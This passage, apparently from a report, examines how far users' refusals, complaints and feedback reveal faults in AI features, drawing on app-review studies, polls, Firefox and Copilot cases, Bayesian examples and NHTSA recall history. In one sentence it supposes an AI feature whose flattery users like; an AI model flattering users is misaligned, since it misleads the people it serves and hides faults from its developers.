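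None of the eight categories covers users' control over AI features. Someone who wrote only that they could not turn the assistant off might be counted under usability or not counted, although this was a central complaint about the Copilot buttons in Windows. Plain dislike of AI has no category either. The table therefore probably understates deployment faults, and it can't show how often people reject AI features because they dislike AI.

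Sorting by keyword is also crude. Kraishan found both a concern and a benefit in 29.0% of the reviews that mentioned AI, and nine out of ten reviews with a concern also matched a benefit. Many people do have mixed feelings about an app, but keyword matching can also count "not helpful" as a benefit, and it can't separate praise for an app's privacy from complaints about it. The ranking of complaints is more trustworthy than the percentages, but it applies only to English-language reviews from the United States, by people who felt strongly enough to write them.

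The mix of complaints changed within a year. Privacy rose from 28.3% of concerns in the first quarter of 2024 to 39.2% at the start of 2025, and complaints about cost increased by 47% after apps introduced new subscriptions in October 2024. A pricing change like this can sharply increase complaints about an AI feature even if the model's behavior stays the same.

Kraishan also argues that people give low ratings when they recognise AI in an app, and that AI they don't notice doesn't lower ratings. This would be the label effect in real products. Apps with AI averaged 3.28 stars and those without it 3.87, but the difference reversed once the analysis adjusted for several features of the reviews, including their length and whether they mentioned AI. The adjustment is questionable because annoyed people tend to write longer reviews and name what annoyed them, so adjusting for these features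 also removes some of the effect of their annoyance. The averages are also inconsistent, since apps with AI average 3.28 stars overall but at least 3.42 in each of the six categories that the paper compares. Kraishan's complaint shares don't depend on these averages, but the argument about unnoticed AI does, and it needs better evidence.

### Rejection after a visible mistake

A person who switches off a feature after seeing it make a mistake has noticed a behaviour fault, but they are not necessarily better off without the feature. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a human. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

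Suppose a phone assistant copies one date in 50 wrongly into its owner's calendar, and the owner gets one in 20 wrong by hand. The owner misses a dentist's appointment because of the assistant, switches it off and then misses more appointments. The owner was reacting to a real mistake, so a developer can learn from the refusal that the assistant makes mistakes people notice and mind. To learn whether it makes more mistakes than people make without it, the developer would have to measure both error rates.

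The term also has a looser meaning. In a presentation of their research, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) define algorithm aversion as a "relative preference for human over an algorithmic decision maker", which does not require anyone to have seen a mistake. A patient who would rather get a diagnosis from a doctor than from a program is averse to algorithms in this sense, even if the program has never been wrong. When a company explains a wave of refusals as algorithm aversion, the distinction matters because only the narrower meaning implies that the feature made an error.

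### People who know more about AI

If knowing about AI made people better at spotting its faults, developers would have reason to pay special attention when knowledgeable users refuse a feature. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less tended to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

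Most of the studies found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Among 234 undergraduates, those who knew less were more willing to let a chatbot do their writing assignments. In another study, 1,006 adults, recruited to match the American population, rated whether they would rather have an AI or a human do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Preference for the AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer on a 25-question test of AI knowledge. The link was weaker, at 0.04 points per correct answer on a shorter test, in a study in which 1,000 people answered questions about AI products in general.

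One explanation is that people who understand AI hold back because they know it invents facts and reflects biases in its training data. If so, their refusals are a good guide to faults. The other explanation, which Tully and colleagues favour, is that understanding AI makes it less exciting. People who don't know how a model produces a joke or a poem find it magical, and the awe makes them want to use it. People who understand the process are less impressed. Their refusals would then show only that the feature did not excite them.

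People who scored low on AI knowledge were keener to use AI than high scorers, even though they generally thought it less capable and less ethical and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. This counts against the simplest form of informed caution. If worry about errors and harm explained the pattern, high scorers should have had the lower opinion of AI. Low scorers were also more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and these answers statistically accounted for part of the link between knowledge and willingness to use AI.

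However, in the last of the seven studies, more knowledgeable people's willingness to use AI depended much more on the task. The study compared tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, with related tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Less knowledgeable people were more willing than knowledgeable people to give AI the first kind of task, and less willing to give it the second. The study's estimates imply a gap of about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale between the two kinds of task among people who scored three points above the average, and about 0.6 among people three points below. When a knowledgeable user turns down an AI feature, the developer therefore has more reason to ask whether AI suits that task, even if the AI's answers are accurate.

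None of these studies gave people a faulty feature to see who noticed. The researchers also measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them about it, so the results do not show that learning about AI puts people off. But if awe attracts the users who know least about AI, developers have reason to treat those users' continued use as only weak evidence that the answers are right.

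### Hostility to the industry

Some people refuse an AI feature because of what they think of AI companies, or of AI's effects on work and the environment. Such views are common in the United States. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 percentage points), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans, so the same AI feature could meet more hostility in one app than in another because of who uses each app.

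Jobs are a large part of the worry. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to run on his local motorway day and night. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

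Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, are another source of anger. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. More people named electricity costs (29%) than job losses (21%) as their greatest concern.

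Opinion of AI differs between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products and to expect more benefits than drawbacks. Tully and colleagues analysed 27 of the 28 countries in an earlier Ipsos survey and found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with less AI expertise. They measured expertise using job titles, coursework and programming activity, which may not reflect what an ordinary phone user knows. The link also shrank by about 40% when they accounted for life expectancy, education and income. If people refuse a feature more often in one country than another, the company therefore can't assume that it works worse there, but should check whether it does, for instance in the local language.

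People can direct this hostility at a feature that has nothing wrong with it. If Theusch's phone started offering accurate summaries of his messages, he might turn them off because of his hostility to self-driving trucks. He can't do much about the trucks, but both are called "AI" and he can turn the summaries off with one tap.

His objection counts as taste, though "taste" is a poor word for fear of losing one's job. His reasons may be excellent, but they concern the industry and its effects, so changing the summaries would not address them. Complaints about data centres are harder to classify. A neighbour whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre has been harmed by AI without agreeing to it, which resembles a deployment fault. But no single summary button causes the increase, and removing one would save the neighbour almost nothing. The complaint is evidence about how the company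 builds and powers its data centres, so the team that designed the button is the wrong one to deal with it.

It is uncertain how often people act on such views. None of these polls asked whether respondents had switched off an AI feature, and use of AI has grown while opinions of it have stayed negative or worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that many more adults were using chatbots than in 2024, and that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. Ipsos found that many people are both excited and nervous about AI, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast can still use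 a chatbot.

Hostility to the industry should therefore explain some refusals, but probably far fewer than one would expect from the polls alone. A person who is angry about data centres has the same reason to switch off every AI feature in an app, so this hostility should raise refusals across all of them, perhaps after a news story. If users abandon the summaries but keep using the translation tool in the same app, anger at the industry is a poor explanation, and the developer should look for a problem with the summaries or how the app presents them.

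## What counts of refusals show and hide

A developer can compare refusals of a summary tool with refusals of a translation tool only if the app lets people refuse each one separately and records their choices. Many apps don't, and even in those that do, the default setting greatly affects the figures.

Suppose 20% of an app's users want an AI feature, 20% don't want it, and 60% don't care enough to open the settings. If the company turns the feature on for everyone, 20% turn it off and the company can report that 80% kept it. If the company leaves it off until people ask for it, 20% turn it on and 80% appear to have declined, even though people's opinions are the same in both cases. If the app has no switch, as with Google's AI Overviews, the company records no refusals.

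### A browser with an off switch

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published figures on how many people refuse AI when refusing is easy. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became its chief executive after telling interviewers that he would bring AI into Firefox, and users protested even though the features were optional. Mozilla then hurried out a set of controls. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, it described an option to block all AI enhancements and separate menus for individual features, and promised that updates would not undo people's choices.

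Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch, and 3% turned off specific features. Most people found features such as translation useful, and users were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI.

Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 2 million people turned everything off. That is enough people to make a protest loud, but it is a small minority of users. Most evidently did not object to AI strongly enough to change their settings, so developers should be slow to treat a loud protest as the opinion of users in general.

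However, the figures don't show that everyone else wanted the features. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains that a feature can be "Available" (people can see and use it), "Enabled" (they have opted in) or "Blocked" (it is hidden). A feature stays "Available" both for people who never noticed it and for people who noticed it, disliked it and ignored it. The percentage also depends on which users the company counts. If 3% of all users block a feature that only one user in ten has noticed, 30% of the people who noticed it have refused it.

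The figures probably leave out some of the strongest objectors. People who left Firefox because of the announcement are no longer users. If Mozilla counted refusals through the browser's usage reports, it also missed people who had turned those reports off, who are likely to be more suspicious than average. The switch for blocking AI may even have reduced the number of refusals by reassuring people that they could do so whenever they liked.

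Enzor-DeMeo's comparison between features is therefore more useful than the totals. Translation and the generative features have the same users and the same settings page, so uncounted objectors and the effort of finding the switch should affect both counts about equally. People may have turned off the generative features because of poor performance or a principled dislike of generative AI, but Mozilla at least knows which features to examine.

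### Removing Copilot from office computers

In April 2026, while it was cutting back the Copilot buttons in Windows, Microsoft gave IT administrators a new way to remove the Copilot app. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) allows this only if the computer also has the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app, the user did not install the Copilot app themselves, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. Users can reinstall it afterwards.

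The conditions make sense for Microsoft's stated purpose of leaving one Copilot app on each computer, but they would make a count of removals a poor measure of refusal. An organisation that wants no Copilot at all can't achieve that with this policy, because it works only on computers that have another Copilot app. If an employee tries Copilot, gets a wrong answer and asks for its removal the next day, the administrator has to wait four weeks, and the wait starts again if anyone opens the app.

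The 28-day condition thus excludes the most informative refusals, those by people who used Copilot recently and may have seen it fail. Administrators can remove or block software in other ways, so the policy doesn't force anyone to keep Copilot, but a count of the policy's use would leave out those removals too. The count would also record administrators' decisions rather than employees' opinions, so one administrator removing unused copies from 5,000 computers would look like 5,000 refusals.

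### Copilot in a subscription

People find it harder to refuse an AI feature when it comes with something they need. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It raised the yearly price from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a "Classic" plan. Microsoft's emails about the change did not mention this option, and subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel.

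In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, took Microsoft to court. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that the company misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel their subscriptions.

Subscribers who did not want Copilot would have appeared differently in Microsoft's figures depending on what they knew. Many who needed Word would have renewed and been recorded as buying a plan with Copilot. Others would have clicked "Cancel subscription", then found and chosen the Classic plan, and Microsoft could count them as retained customers. From January 2025, subscribers could also disable Copilot. Anyone who did so on the more expensive plan would appear as a refusal in the usage data but as a Copilot customer in the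 accounts.

The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, believes many customers would have chosen the Classic plan if they had known about it. Microsoft partly tested this in November 2025, when it admitted that it "could have been clearer" and emailed Australian subscribers about the plan. In the email, posted on its help site Microsoft Learn (2025), the company offered to refund the price difference to people who switched by 31 December.

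But even a complete count of the people who switched would not show how many rejected Copilot. The Classic plan was cheaper and didn't include Copilot, so people who liked Copilot but didn't think it was worth an extra A$50 a year would have switched too. Microsoft could separate the two motives only by offering plans with and without Copilot at the same price. CX Today's *Microsoft’s refund glitch deepens customer trust challenge amid Australian legal action* also reports problems with the refund offer. These problems may have stopped some people from switching.

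By July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence, but the court had not ruled. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out the company's arguments. Microsoft accepts that its emails and blog post left out the Classic plan. It calls the plan a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and says that a software subscription naturally includes new features as they arrive. Maddocks thinks the court will find these arguments hard to accept, because the emails appeared to set out customers' choices but omitted a cheaper one.

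European regulators are looking at the same change. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, concerned that Microsoft had moved consumers to the more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA plans to gather evidence until December and has made no finding. Whether or not Microsoft broke the law, people who did not know they could keep their old plan were not choosing Copilot over it, so their renewals are weak evidence that they wanted Copilot.

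The ACCC learned of the problem from consumer complaints, including a large number of reports and comments in forums such as Reddit. It says the reports were crucial, particularly in revealing where in the cancellation process the Classic plan appeared. Anyone could check such a report by starting to cancel. Microsoft could have inferred from a rise in cancellations that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was price, Copilot or something else.

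### What people can report through a feedback form

Unlike an off switch, a feedback form can record why someone rejected an AI feature, if people find and understand the form. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied such forms in a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. They compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Google Search, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six of eBay's own features.

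The researchers then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to rate the forms in 12 products on 11 criteria, such as how easy a form was to find and how clearly it was worded. Each person rated three products. Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a prototype of a better form while imagining that an AI feature had given them, for example, a biased or inaccurate response.

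Many feedback forms were hard to find. Some appeared only when people hovered over an answer with a mouse or held a finger on it. A few products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their phone apps, and others accepted positive and negative feedback on the web but asked phone users only for negative feedback. A company that compared complaints from web and phone users could therefore see a difference even if the feature worked equally well for both.

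Even when the buttons were visible, testers disagreed about whether a thumbs-down applied to the answer in front of them or to the whole feature. A thumbs-down on an email summary could mean that the summary was wrong or that the person wanted no summaries. Some testers who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, at first ignored the thumbs and looked for a "report" option or customer support. If other users do the same, a company that counts only thumbs will miss some of its most serious complaints.

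Forms that offered a list of problems always covered the quality of the answer, such as its relevance, accuracy and tone. Only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those made people go a level down to find these options. Several labels were jargon, such as "overactive refusal" and "text rendering", and one product listed "Being lazy" without explaining the term. These categories give people no obvious place to object that they never asked for the feature, so many complaints about deployment faults probably end up under "other" or go unreported.

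Most products did not indicate what would happen to the feedback or who would see it. Some testers doubted that the product team would read their feedback or fix the problem, which gives people even less reason to spend time complaining.

Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below the AI's answer, followed by an optional list of problems and a comment box, with a separate "Report a problem" option elsewhere. They also suggest merging categories that confused testers. Legal, copyright and privacy problems, for example, would share one heading because testers had trouble judging what counted as each. This makes the form easier to use, but a developer who sees that box ticked can't tell whether the AI copied someone's work or the company took someone's data. The user would have to explain which in the comment box, and many people leave it empty.

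The study is good evidence that these design problems exist in well-known products, and smaller companies with fewer designers probably do no better. It is weaker evidence of how people behave when something goes wrong, because the 13 testers were acting out problems they had not had. The researchers tested whether people could use the form, but not whether its reports helped developers find more faults.

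Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue in *Constraining Participation* that the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourages frequent, simple comments from individuals about performance. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% had written a comment. Of the reasons listed for writing their latest comment, the most common was to contribute to AI development and the least common was to raise a social or ethical concern.

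People had to send ChatGPT a prompt before they could give feedback, so anyone who refused to use it could not explain why through the feedback form. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Of the 78 people who had given no feedback, about a third said they did not know they could, which was the most common reason. These people had not decided against complaining, so their silence is no evidence that they were satisfied.

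Cooper and Zafiroglu deliberately recruited people who had given feedback, so their percentages don't show what share of ChatGPT users give it. They also didn't compare ChatGPT's feedback form with another. The form's design may have steered people towards commenting on performance, or people who write to a software company may mostly care whether the software works. OpenAI has changed the form since the survey, adding a list of problems by May 2024.

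### What clicks and retention measure

Companies usually have far more data on what people do than on what they write. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that clicks, response times, retention and task completion show whether a product achieves its deployer's goals, but not whether it serves the user's goals, such as being able to check an answer.

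A parent may tap on a summary of a school's message, finish reading in five seconds and come back the next day, so all three measures look good even if the summary left out a deadline. An A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one, could favour the version that omits deadlines because its summaries are shorter.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe two hypothetical medical tools built on the same model. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, one tool answers at once and the other first asks about the patient's history, medication and allergies. A doctor in a hurry might well abandon the second tool, even if it is safer for patients. The refusals would then count against the more careful design, and they would not be evidence about the model, since both tools use the same one.

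Vishwarupe and colleagues make their argument about usage data in only a short passage of a paper on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and they don't support it with data from a deployed product. They want companies to measure more of what users need, in a standard way, but they don't reject usage data.

A deployer's goals and its users' goals also overlap more than the argument suggests. A parent who misses three deadlines will probably stop trusting the summaries, and retention will fall. Usage data is reasonably good feedback when people soon notice a problem and can easily leave, but poor feedback when the harm appears late, people never connect it with the feature, or a bundle keeps them paying.

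### From a signal to a probability

A developer who sees a wave of rejection, meaning an unusual rise in switch-offs, cancellations and complaints, wants to know how likely it is that the feature has a fault. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a fault before the developer sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal follows faulty features divided by how often it follows sound ones.

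Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of AI features have a behaviour fault or a deployment fault, and that a wave of rejection follows 60% of faulty features and 20% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so a wave of rejection raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which 100 are faulty. If 60 of the faulty features and 180 of the 900 sound ones meet a wave of refusals, only 60 of the 240 waves, or a quarter, point to a real fault. Faulty features are three times as likely to cause a wave, but most waves are false alarms because there are nine times as many sound features. A 25% chance of a fault is still a good reason to investigate a feature before deciding whether to withdraw it.

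The absence of a wave is also evidence, and it is mildly reassuring. Of the 760 features that meet no wave, 40 are faulty, so the probability that a feature is faulty falls from 10% to about 5%. But this also means that 40 of the 100 faulty features meet no wave.

Specific complaints that the developer can reproduce are much stronger evidence of a fault. People can be angry about a feature that works, but they can rarely give working instructions for reproducing a fault that doesn't exist. Suppose such complaints follow 40% of faulty features and 2% of sound ones, perhaps because the developer reproduced behaviour that turned out to be harmless. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the probability of a fault to about 69%. Only 58 features receive these complaints, compared with 240 that meet a wave, but 40 of the 58 are faulty.

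Suppose a hidden off switch or a bundle prevents nine out of ten waves of refusals, whether or not the feature is faulty. Waves then follow 6% of faulty features and 2% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so a wave is as strong a sign of a fault as before. But the absence of a wave now lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9.6%. If a company removes the off switch and people can't refuse the feature at all, the absence of refusals leaves the probability at exactly 10% and is no evidence that the feature works.

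If users like the fault, as they may like flattery, a wave can be evidence against a fault. Suppose waves follow only 10% of those faulty features and still follow 20% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so a wave lowers the probability of a fault to about 5%, and the absence of a wave raises it slightly, to about 11%. A developer who assumed the usual ratio of 3 would mistake a wave for evidence of a fault and its absence for evidence that the feature is sound.

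| Signal (all rates invented) | Follows faulty features | Follows sound features | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault if it appears | Chance of a fault if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of rejection | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 5.3% |
| Specific, reproducible complaints | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% | 6.4% |
| Wave, when refusing is hard | 6% | 2% | 3 | 25% | 9.6% |
| Wave, when users like the fault | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 11.1% |

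How common faults are to begin with matters as much as the complaints. If only 1% of a careful company's features have faults, the same specific complaints raise the probability of a fault to about 17%, not 69%. A developer should therefore take a complaint about a new, hastily tested feature more seriously than the same complaint about one that has worked well for years.

Multiplying the ratios for several signals is right only if the signals are independent once it is known whether the feature has a fault. For a wave and specific complaints, multiplying would give 3 × 20 = 60, and a probability of about 87%, but these two signals are often not independent. A single well-documented complaint can start a wave when thousands of people share it, and the wave then adds little evidence beyond the complaint itself.

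To replace the invented rates with real ones, a company would have to look for faults as carefully in features that draw no protests as in those that do. Otherwise it will probably count the 40 faulty features that drew no protests as successes.

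## Consumer complaints as early warnings of product recalls

Complaints about older products can supply some of the real rates that are missing for AI features. American regulators have collected complaints about cars and household goods for decades. Manufacturers later recalled some of those products, withdrawing or repairing them because of a defect. Researchers can check how early the complaints pointed to the defect, and how often similar complaints were not followed by a recall.

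### How a car complaint becomes a product recall

Anyone in the United States can report a dangerous car to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, even if they don't own it. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), staff first remove complaints unrelated to safety, such as those about the quality of seat upholstery. Teams that each cover particular manufacturers then read the rest and look for patterns.

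They then rank possible defects by severity and frequency. Severity depends on how badly the defect could injure someone and on whether the driver would notice it in time. In NHTSA's general-purpose matrix, a defect that could kill without warning gets the top rating once it reaches the second of five frequency levels, while one that gives some warning and causes moderate injuries has to reach the fifth.

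NHTSA does not require a set number of complaints to open an investigation, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. On 13 November 2026 it opened one after 701 complaints about Honda and Acura engines that switched off when the car stopped, as designed, and then failed to restart. The same day it opened another after five reports, which alleged that the chest clip on a child's car seat broke into small pieces. At least one child had put a piece in their mouth.

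An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical documents and its own records of complaints. If questions remain, NHTSA begins an engineering analysis, which may include tests. It aims to finish the first stage within eight months and the second within 18. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually begin one before the agency reaches a formal finding. The law requires them to report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about it.

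NHTSA opens very few investigations relative to the number of complaints it receives. The quarterly figures in its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* add up to 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations in the year to March 2026, or about 2,000 complaints per investigation. Most recalls also begin without the regulator. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 997 recalls in 2025 and classes only 123 as influenced by NHTSA. But those 123 covered about half of the 31.3 million vehicles and pieces of equipment recalled that year.

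### The GM ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch turned too easily, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. An audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), links more than 110 deaths to the switch and concludes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had data on the defect as early as 2003.

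Some of those early complaints described the fault precisely. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when their knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches and "Unknown or Other". In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and described how a service manager had turned the ignition switch by knocking her key chain with his knee.

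NHTSA missed such complaints partly because it received so many. At the time of the audit, one employee did all the initial screening, roughly 330 complaints per working day, and spent about half of each day on other duties. He set aside about 90% of them, often within seconds. He estimated that half to three quarters of complaints named the wrong part of the car. Manufacturers' reports were no more reliable, and NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

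But NHTSA also had the explanation in a report that its staff read. In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts that had switched off while moving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and prevented the air bags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report that year, but neither noted the link between the ignition and the air bags.

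In November 2007 NHTSA considered, but declined, a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to deploy in 29 crashes of Cobalts and Ions, which killed four people. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no written justification, but staff remembered two reasons. They believed the air bags had not deployed because the drivers wore no seat belts and the cars had left the road, a belief that reflected a poor understanding of how the air bags worked. NHTSA's air bag investigator also argued that the rate of such complaints was about the same as for comparable cars. In 2010 a colleague suggested another look, but dropped the idea because the complaint rate was falling.

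NHTSA checked whether an unusual number of people had complained about the Cobalt, and the number looked ordinary. The trooper instead read a handful of the complaints. Complaint rates are a sensible way to rank thousands of possible defects, but NHTSA also had a 2005 complaint about a fault that a service manager had reproduced, which was much stronger evidence.

GM's own investigators faced a different obstacle, a part number that hadn't changed when the part did. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts that in April 2006 a GM engineer named DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Someone at GM later noticed that the air bag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed, but DeGiorgio denied it. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*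 (2014), Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's inquiry, found that the unchanged number kept investigators from learning for years what had happened. The pattern of failures had correctly shown an improvement, but investigators couldn't trace it to the new switch.

NHTSA began reorganising its defects office in 2016, according to the Office of Inspector General (2023). In 2019 it judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, raised issues that needed further review. The earlier screener had passed on about 10%. The two figures may not be fully comparable, but such a large gap suggests that far more complaints now get a second reading.

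### Searching two million complaints for spikes

If NHTSA's staff could not read every complaint carefully, software might have helped them decide where to focus. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 2.05 million complaints that NHTSA received between 1995 and October 2025. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company DrivePulse, so they may have a commercial interest in the method.

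A popular car attracts more complaints than a rare one even if it is no more dangerous, so raw counts are misleading. For each vehicle model and each component, such as the engine, the software therefore calculates an indicator every day:

δ = log(C) × D(P₁, P₂)

C is the number of complaints about that component in that model over the past year. P₁ is the model's share of complaints, P₂ is the norm, and D measures the gap between them in standardised units. The logarithm gives more weight to gaps based on more complaints, but the weight grows slowly, so a gap based on 800 complaints gets about three times the weight of the same gap based on eight. A gap based on a single complaint gets no weight, because the logarithm of one is zero.

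The paper's two shares are not comparable as defined. P₁ is the model's share of all complaints about the component, while P₂ is the component's share of all complaints about all vehicles. Suppose NHTSA receives 10,000 complaints in a year, of which 2,000 are about engines, and one model accounts for 250 complaints, of which 100 are about its engine. Then P₁ is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%, and P₂ is 20%, so the engine seems to draw unusually few complaints. But 100 of the model's 250 complaints, or 40%, are about the engine, which is twice the 20% for all vehicles. Only this second comparison would correct for sales, which is the paper's aim, so the published definition is probably a mistake. If the software really uses it, the results are hard to interpret.

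To find spikes, the software converts δ to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is normal, and averages it over 180 days. It flags a period when a statistical test gives at least 99% confidence that the average is above 0.65. It merges flagged periods less than a year apart into one "event" and discards events with too few complaints. The software found 15,490 events in NHTSA's complaints, across 1,882 models. Half of the events involved eight complaints or fewer.

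Jones and colleagues then looked for events related to the GM ignition switch defect. For the 24 models in GM's eight ignition switch campaigns, they kept electrical system events whose summaries, written by a language model, contained the word "ignition". For 19 of the 24 models (79%), at least one event began before the product recall. On average, these early events began 7.43 years before the recall.

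The best individual results are convincing. The software flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and, based on 29 complaints in a year, the Cobalt in June 2006. Both dates fit what the inspector general found by reading the files. The average is less convincing because it includes an event that began 16.3 years before the product recall, in about 1997, when GM had not yet built any Cobalts or Ions. That event may reflect a separate ignition problem in an older car. The paper also prominently reports that 62% of the early events fell between 2001 and 2007, when GM supposedly knew of the defect, but it dates GM's knowledge to 2004 or 2005.

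The researchers also knew which models, system and word to look for, whereas an analyst in 2006 would have had to pick out the Cobalt from all the other events active at the time. The 15,490 events were spread across 1,882 models, an average of about eight each, so an early event would not have made a model unusual. The paper does not report how often the same search would find "ignition" events in cars that never had an ignition recall. Without that figure, the 79% can't be converted into a likelihood ratio, which would show how strongly an event points to a later recall.

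Jones and colleagues call the GM case their only detailed validation and write that it may be typical, or the best or worst case. Many product recalls come without a spike in complaints, because the manufacturer found the defect in its own warranty data or violated a technical standard in a way no driver would notice. Many spikes also lead to no recall. Some of these reflect poor service or faults that endanger nobody, but others may reflect real defects that nobody acted on, as happened for years with the Cobalt. The researchers could not tell these apart from the records, so they could not calculate how often a spike is a false alarm. They also distrust studies that report high accuracy in predicting recalls, because these often train the software on complaints made later than the ones it is supposed to predict from.

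### Finding hazards in online reviews

Most people who have trouble with a product never contact a regulator, but some write a review. Bhat and Culotta (2017), in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, trained software to find reports of danger among 915,446 Amazon reviews of baby products. They used 2,010 complaints about children's products from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission as examples of hazards, and a sample of five-star Amazon reviews as harmless examples.

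They then examined 86 recalled products that had at least ten reviews each. For 45% of the products, the software flagged at least one review from before the recall as reporting a hazard. One buyer wrote that the front end of a double stroller had collapsed when two pins popped out. The stroller was recalled 592 days later because its front wheel assembly could break.

To measure the software's accuracy, Bhat and Culotta labelled 448 reviews by hand, 97 as hazardous and 351 as harmless. The software found 82.8% of the hazardous reviews, and 85.8% of the reviews it flagged were hazardous. These figures imply that it flagged about 80 hazardous reviews and 13 harmless ones, or about 3.8% of the harmless reviews. It was therefore about 22 times as likely to flag a hazardous review as a harmless one, a figure known as the likelihood ratio.

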